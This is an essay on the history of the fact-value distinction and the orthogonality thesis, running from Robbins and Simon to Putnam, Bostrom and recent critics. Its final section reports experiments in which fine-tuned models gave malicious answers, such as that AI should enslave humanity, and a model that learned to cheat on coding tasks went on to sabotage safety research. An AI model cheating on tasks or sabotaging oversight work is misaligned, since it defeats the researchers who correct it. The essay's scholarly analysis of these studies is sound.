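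A sequence like this proves little unless someone passed the idea on. If two parish churches have the same pointed arches, the second mason's accounts may record a visit to the first church, which would document an influence. Or the masons may never have heard of each other, but found the same solution because both had to hold up a heavy roof over a wide nave. In that case the churches share a structure, from which we can learn something about roofs but not about who copied whom. It is also possible that the arches are only superficially alike.

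### Robbins on ends and means

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) defined economics as the study of how people pursue their ends with scarce means that have other uses. He inferred that economics is "entirely neutral between ends". For example, if a preacher persuaded a town devoted to wine and other sensual pleasures to repent and build churches, the rent of vineyards would fall and the rent of stone quarries would rise. An economist could explain both changes with the same theory she used before the town repented.

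Robbins therefore thinks that only a way of pursuing an end can be uneconomical, never the end itself. A tariff on wheat is uneconomical if the aim is to give shoppers as much as possible of what they want to buy. If the citizens want a secure supply of food in wartime and are willing to pay more for bread to get it, an economist can object only by showing that they could have the same security for less. She can also tell them what they are giving up. According to Robbins, choosing rationally just means choosing with full awareness of the alternatives one rejects.

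Robbins supports this with a contrast between "is" and "ought". Watching people at a market can show us how the price of pork varies, but not whether it is wrong to value pork. Analysis can often settle a disagreement about means. If people disagree about ends, Robbins writes, "it is a case of thy blood or mine", or of live and let live if the matter is less important. He imagines a committee made up of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. Its members would never agree about the ethics of lending at interest, but they might agree, except perhaps for Lenin, about the effects of regulating interest rates.

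Robbins's view resembles that of Ayer, who said that moral arguments end in abuse once people agree about the facts. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (2004) suspected that the logical positivists had influenced Robbins. According to Mises Review, he followed the economist Vivian Walsh in holding that their influence was crucial. Ayer's book came out in 1936, too late to have influenced Robbins, but the Vienna Circle had published its manifesto in 1929, so some positivist influence was possible.

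In his footnotes, though, Robbins refers to Max Weber's essay on value-freedom as "quite definitive" on keeping value judgements out of science. Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, notes that Robbins cites Carl Menger, Ludwig von Mises, Frank Fetter, Richard Strigl and Hans Mayer for his definition of economics. Most of these men worked in Vienna, as the Vienna Circle did, but they were economists of the Austrian school. Mises spent much of his career attacking positivism, which his brother Richard defended. Mongin (2018) finds two arguments behind Robbins's separation of economics from ethics, one from value-neutrality and one from Hume's is-ought gap, and thinks that neither supports so strong a conclusion. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* also doubts that Robbins took his argument from the positivists. Robbins's debt to Weber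 is documented, but his likeness to Ayer has not so far been shown to reflect any influence.

Robbins did not want economists to keep quiet about ethics either. He compares them to botanists, who may have views on the layout of gardens even though botany is not a branch of aesthetics. Colander says in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?* that Robbins thought advice on policy must include value judgements, and that later economists forgot this part of his message. According to *Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011), most economics textbooks still contain his basic principles, although the analysis of means and ends is less neutral than it looks. For example, a firm that finds the cheapest way to get rid of its waste has already decided whether to count the costs to people downstream.

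Robbins was describing a division of labour between economists and everybody else. The ends he discussed were human ones, and he had no view about which ends a possible mind could have. Someone could accept the whole *Essay* and still believe that all sufficiently intelligent creatures would come to want the same things.

### Utility without content

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to attach numbers to a person's preferences by asking her to choose between gambles. Suppose that a woman would rather spend a week in Rome than in Bath, and would rather spend it in Bath than at home. Give Rome the number 1 and home the number 0. Now offer her either Bath for certain or a lottery ticket that may send her to Rome and otherwise leaves her at home. If she finds the two offers equally attractive when the chance of Rome is 0.7, then:

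utility of Bath = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, but once we have fixed them the number for Bath follows from her choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that numbers of this kind fit *all* her choices between gambles, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, as long as her preferences meet some conditions. In the usual modern version there are four:

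- She can compare any two prospects, if only to find them equally good.
- If she prefers one prospect to a second, and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.
- If she ranks Bath between Rome and home, some gamble on Rome and home is exactly as good to her as Bath.
- If she prefers Rome to Bath, she prefers a ticket with some chance of Rome to a ticket that offers the same chance of Bath and is otherwise identical.

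These conditions limit the pattern of her preferences, not what she prefers. A woman who would rather stay at home than see Rome can meet them equally well, and so can a paperclip maximiser. Bostrom makes the same division between a general skill and a goal that can vary freely. But the theorem doesn't rest on any doctrine about moral language. A moral realist who thinks some preferences are objectively better can accept every step of the proof.

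Putnam rejects the first condition. Someone might have to choose between an ascetic religious life and a life of pleasure, and be unable to rank them. An economist may say that this person finds them equally good, but then she should be happy to toss a coin, and that idea may repel her. If Putnam is right, some reasonable people have no utility function. A paperclip maximiser could still have one, because it can compare any two numbers of paperclips.

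Morgenstern had closer personal links with the Vienna Circle than Robbins did. He worked in Vienna until 1938 and knew Karl Menger, a mathematician in the Circle and the son of the economist Carl Menger. Karl Menger had tried to study norms by grouping people according to the norms they held, and he also wrote about how people value gambles. Morgenstern admired this work, so it is fair to say that it influenced him. He could learn from it how to apply mathematics to people's aims, whatever those aims were, but not that moral sentences lack factual meaning.

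### Simon's debt to the positivists

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a study of how people make decisions in organisations, Simon says that he takes the logical positivists' conclusions about facts and values as his starting point. He had attended Carnap's classes at the University of Chicago. *Are proverbs really so bad?*, an article on his place in the study of public administration, credits him with defining and promoting the logical positivism that dominated the field in America from the 1950s.

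Herbert Simon wanted a science of administration, and EBSCO's *Simon Publishes Administrative Behavior* reports that he thought earlier writers on management had mixed factual statements with ethical ones. A fire chief choosing a site for a new station, for example, might rely on the factual premise that an engine kept by the river can reach most houses within five minutes, which may be false. She might also rely on the ethical premise that a life on an outlying farm matters as much as one in the town centre. Simon thought evidence could show only the first kind of premise to be correct or incorrect, so we can assess the chief's decision only in relation to aims that she or the town council has set.

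Diamantopoulos (2007) objects that a strict separation of this kind is almost impossible in real decisions, and that efficiency belongs to the whole decision, not just its factual part. The fire chief's case supports this objection. "Five minutes is soon enough" sounds like a fact about fires, but it also depends on how many deaths the town is willing to accept. Simon could reply that we can always divide such a sentence further, into the number of deaths to expect and the number to tolerate, but Putnam disputes this.

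In the mid-1950s Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote some of the first AI programs. Given a starting point, a goal and the permitted moves, their General Problem Solver looked for a difference between the current state and the goal, and then for a move that would reduce it. It used the same method to prove theorems and to get travellers across a river in a small boat. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), Simon described human reason in similar terms. He thought we can use reason to work out how to reach a goal but not to decide which goal to pursue, and he called it a "gun for hire" that will serve good goals or bad. Horkheimer had earlier described reason in nearly the same way, but as a criticism.

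Simon, a founder of AI, learned to separate facts from values partly from the logical positivists, and later described reason much as Bostrom describes intelligence. This is the best evidence for a line of descent from the positivists to Bostrom, but it is weak in one respect. Simon thought that people in organisations lack the time and knowledge to maximise anything. He thought they look for an option that is good enough, as a man selling his house may take the first offer above a certain price instead of waiting for the best one. The paperclip maximiser is much more like the agent that von Neumann and Morgenstern described than like the people Simon described.

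### What writers on AI cite

The standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995 and later editions), describes a rational agent as one that chooses the action it expects to score best on a performance measure chosen by its designers. In their chapter on the history of the field, Russell and Norvig mention logical positivism as a theory of knowledge, but they trace the idea that reasoning starts from a given end to Aristotle, who remarked that a doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. They present Newell and Simon's program as a later version of Aristotle's method.

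If Aristotle separated means from ends in this way, the separation is more than two thousand years older than the Vienna Circle. He also thought that reason could discover what a good human life is, which is why Horkheimer counted him among the believers in objective reason. A philosopher can therefore hold that we reason *from* ends in most of our planning without holding that we cannot reason about the ends themselves. Finding the first idea in a textbook is poor evidence that the second is there too.

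Bostrom cites Russell and Norvig only for a formula that gives the value of a piece of information. His reference list includes modern defenders of Hume's theory of motivation, but not Robbins, Simon, any member of the Vienna Circle, or even Hume, whom he discusses in the text. He does cite Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which draws on Horkheimer to attack treating reason as a mere instrument, but he cites it for a remark about chatbots.

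Armstrong cites Hume's *Treatise* but no member of the Vienna Circle. The most important idea he mentions is the classical rational agent, which maximises a utility function and, he writes, "encapsulates the Orthogonality thesis".

Reference lists are weak evidence about shared assumptions, since people seldom cite a source for something that everyone around them takes for granted. Students of decision theory learn to write beliefs as probabilities and aims as utilities, and may never hear of Weber or Carnap. Bostrom and Armstrong very probably owe the form of their thesis to this convention, but it is harder to trace it to positivism. Two people with the same expectations can choose differently, so decision theorists would have needed separate symbols for what an agent expects and what it wants even without the Vienna Circle.

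### How a distinction became a dichotomy

Putnam accepted a distinction between facts and values but objected to a dichotomy, the claim that every meaningful judgement belongs on one side or the other and none on both. A shop can keep books and gifts on separate shelves without implying that no book is a gift.

Putnam thought that the fact-value dichotomy began with Hume's is-ought gap and that the logical positivists inflated it. Faerna explains that, for Putnam, each version rested on a more general division. Hume divided knowledge into relations of ideas and matters of fact. He thought of an idea as something like a picture of its object, and nobody can picture the wrongness of a murder in addition to the knife and the blood. The positivists divided meaningful statements into those that are true by definition and those that experience can test, and they concluded that ethics belonged to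 neither class.

The positivists had to say what a fact is, and First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy* summarises the difficulty Putnam saw. By the 1920s physicists accepted atoms and their parts, which nobody could observe, yet for more than a decade the positivists kept something like Hume's notion of a fact. Carnap later distinguished words for what we observe, such as "red", from theoretical words, such as "electron". Putnam asks where "cruel" belongs. We can see a man beating a donkey, but we don't see the cruelty as we see the colour of the donkey's coat, and physicists don't use the word in their theories. Putnam thinks the dichotomy depended on a poor account of facts from the start.

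Putnam also uses an argument by the American philosopher W. V. Quine against the positivists' other boundary, between sentences that are true by definition and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Quine held that we cannot neatly separate the two, because we test our beliefs against experience as a group. When a prediction fails, scientists have some choice about which belief to give up. Simplicity and coherence guide that choice, and Putnam counts these as values too.

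Mayer (2023), in *On Putnam's concept of practical rationality*, finds that about half of Putnam's reviewers thought the entanglement of facts and values was old news, while the others defended the dichotomy between them. She also warns against reading Hume as an early positivist, because detaching morality from reason doesn't necessarily detach it from belief or truth.

### Words that describe and judge at once

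"Cruel" is Putnam's main example of an entangled word. If a neighbour tells a mother that her son's new teacher is very cruel, the neighbour both describes the teacher's behaviour and criticises him. But a historian can also write that a king was unusually cruel, or that the cruelty of his officials provoked a rebellion, which is an explanation that evidence can count for or against.

An emotivist will want to split the word "cruel" into a neutral description, perhaps "causing great suffering", and an expression of disapproval. Putnam replies that surgeons caused terrible suffering before there were anaesthetics, and most of them were not cruel. And someone who deliberately leads a gifted young person into a life of dissipation to ruin her talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. We could add conditions about motives and about what people deserve, but Putnam doubts that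 anybody could choose the right ones without already seeing things from an evaluative point of view.

Putnam's argument suggests an objection to the orthogonality thesis, though he did not make it. The objection resembles the argument that a machine would have to learn moral truths to predict human resistance, but it concerns the meaning of words. If only a mind that shares our evaluations can apply "cruel" to new cases, a paperclip maximiser will keep misjudging which of its measures people will find cruel. It will therefore fail to foresee revolts, which will make it less intelligent in Bostrom's own sense.

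Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can similarly reply that the machine needs to know only what people will *call* cruel and what they will do about it, and that it can track this without caring. Putnam's followers can say that the machine would have to imitate the outlook of somebody who cares. They may be right, but a novelist also has to take up a jealous husband's point of view to work out what he will do next, and she can do so without becoming jealous herself.

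The objection may fail even if Putnam is right about "cruel". Suppose "those measures were cruel" states a truth that no neutral words could state. This would refute Ayer, but the machine might still know this truth and carry on with the measures. Putnam seems to allow such cases, since Mayer describes him as an externalist about reasons, someone who thinks that a person can have a reason to act that is unconnected to anything she wants.

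### Whether intelligence and values come apart in practice

Recent critics have argued less about words and more about how minds work. According to the obliqueness thesis, published in 2024, an agent's values shift as it becomes more intelligent, in ways that depend on its starting values and on what it learns, rather than staying fixed or converging on one set of values.

One argument that an agent's preferences depend partly on its intelligence starts from the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem places on preferences. A less intelligent agent will often violate them. If it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until it has no money left. A more intelligent agent would notice and change its preferences, so at least their pattern depends on its intelligence.

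Another argument is that an agent has to understand its goal in terms of some picture of the world, and learning can destroy that picture. For example, a medieval physician might have the final goal of keeping the four humours of the body in balance. If he studied modern physiology, he would learn that the humours don't exist. He might then decide that he had really wanted people to be healthy, or he might try to keep certain fluids at certain levels. His old goal doesn't determine which he should do. Human values may have a similar problem if they involve ideas, such as personal identity, that a better theory would replace.

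These are good arguments against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, in which no goal makes intelligence harder to achieve. They are weaker against Bostrom's wording. A paperclip maximiser's preferences are already consistent, and a chemist who learns that steel is mostly empty space can still recognise a paperclip. The changes these arguments describe also do not tend to remove bad goals in particular. If anything, a new theory of the world seems more likely to leave "human flourishing" without a clear meaning than "bent wire of roughly this shape".

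An argument from 2026 is based on selection pressure. Its supporters grant that a paperclip maximiser could exist and that a superintelligence need not be kind, but they deny that we should expect a machine with such a goal. They argue that wherever machines compete, one devoted to paperclips has to keep translating "paperclip" into the terms of its latest physics, while a rival that values intelligence for its own sake can skip this work and improve itself. On this view, the machines that survived in the long run would want only more intelligence, not paperclips or human welfare.

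Critics can reply that a paperclip maximiser also has a strong reason to make itself more intelligent, because it would then make more paperclips. Remembering what a paperclip is may take very few resources, and a machine might gain control early and face no more rivals. Supporters answer that keeping control of a changing world forever would require more and more intelligence. This dispute is hard to settle, but it is about which machines would win, and both sides can agree that the losing machines are possible.

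A more ambitious argument comes from *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which claims that no real intelligence could keep knowledge and values apart as classical decision theory does. The obstacle is the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out the few consequences worth considering from an endless number of possible ones. In chess a player has about 30 moves to choose from at each of about 60 turns, which gives:

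30<sup>60</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences

That is more than the number of particles in the universe. Animals cope because their values direct their attention. A bird spits out a bitter berry without having to work out whether it is poisonous. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have no such guidance and would have to examine everything. If it set out to remove every obstacle, it would replace wooden beams with metal ones because of termites, then have to deal with rust, then consider concrete, and never finish.

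Chess is a poor example, because computers play it far better than people do, and they don't examine all those sequences. DeepMind's program AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned by playing against itself, guided only by the rules and the results of its games, and became very good at judging which positions were promising. An agent needs something to direct its attention, but a single final goal can do this, because the agent can learn from experience which smaller things tend to serve that goal. Such heuristics may be much harder to learn in the open world than on a chessboard, and nobody has shown that they are enough, but this difficulty applies to any single goal, however admirable.

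*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also denies that the thesis applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on the grounds that they learn values and knowledge together from human writing. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will continue with something like "wrong", because that is what people usually write. Asked to design a paperclip factory, it will not suggest using human flesh as a raw material. These examples are illustrations, not tests. The paper accepts that developers have to train models to refuse to help bomb-makers and blackmailers, and that users sometimes get round the training. If knowledge and good values always came together, developers would need much less of this training.

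Experiments on trained models complicate the picture. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions about unrelated subjects, the model then gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice and got malicious answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming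 tasks also began to sabotage safety research. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour did not appear.

In these models, values seem to be linked, so engineers who change one may unintentionally change others. This counts against the idea that people could set a machine's goals one at a time, and it matters a great deal for predicting what training will produce. It has much less bearing on the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which agents are possible. Betley and colleagues also used a few thousand examples to produce a malicious model and a helpful one from the same system, with largely the same knowledge. That result fits the orthogonality thesis better than it fits the view that models acquire human values from human writing. The support is modest, because a tendency to give nasty answers is not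 yet a final goal and GPT-4o was not a superintelligence.
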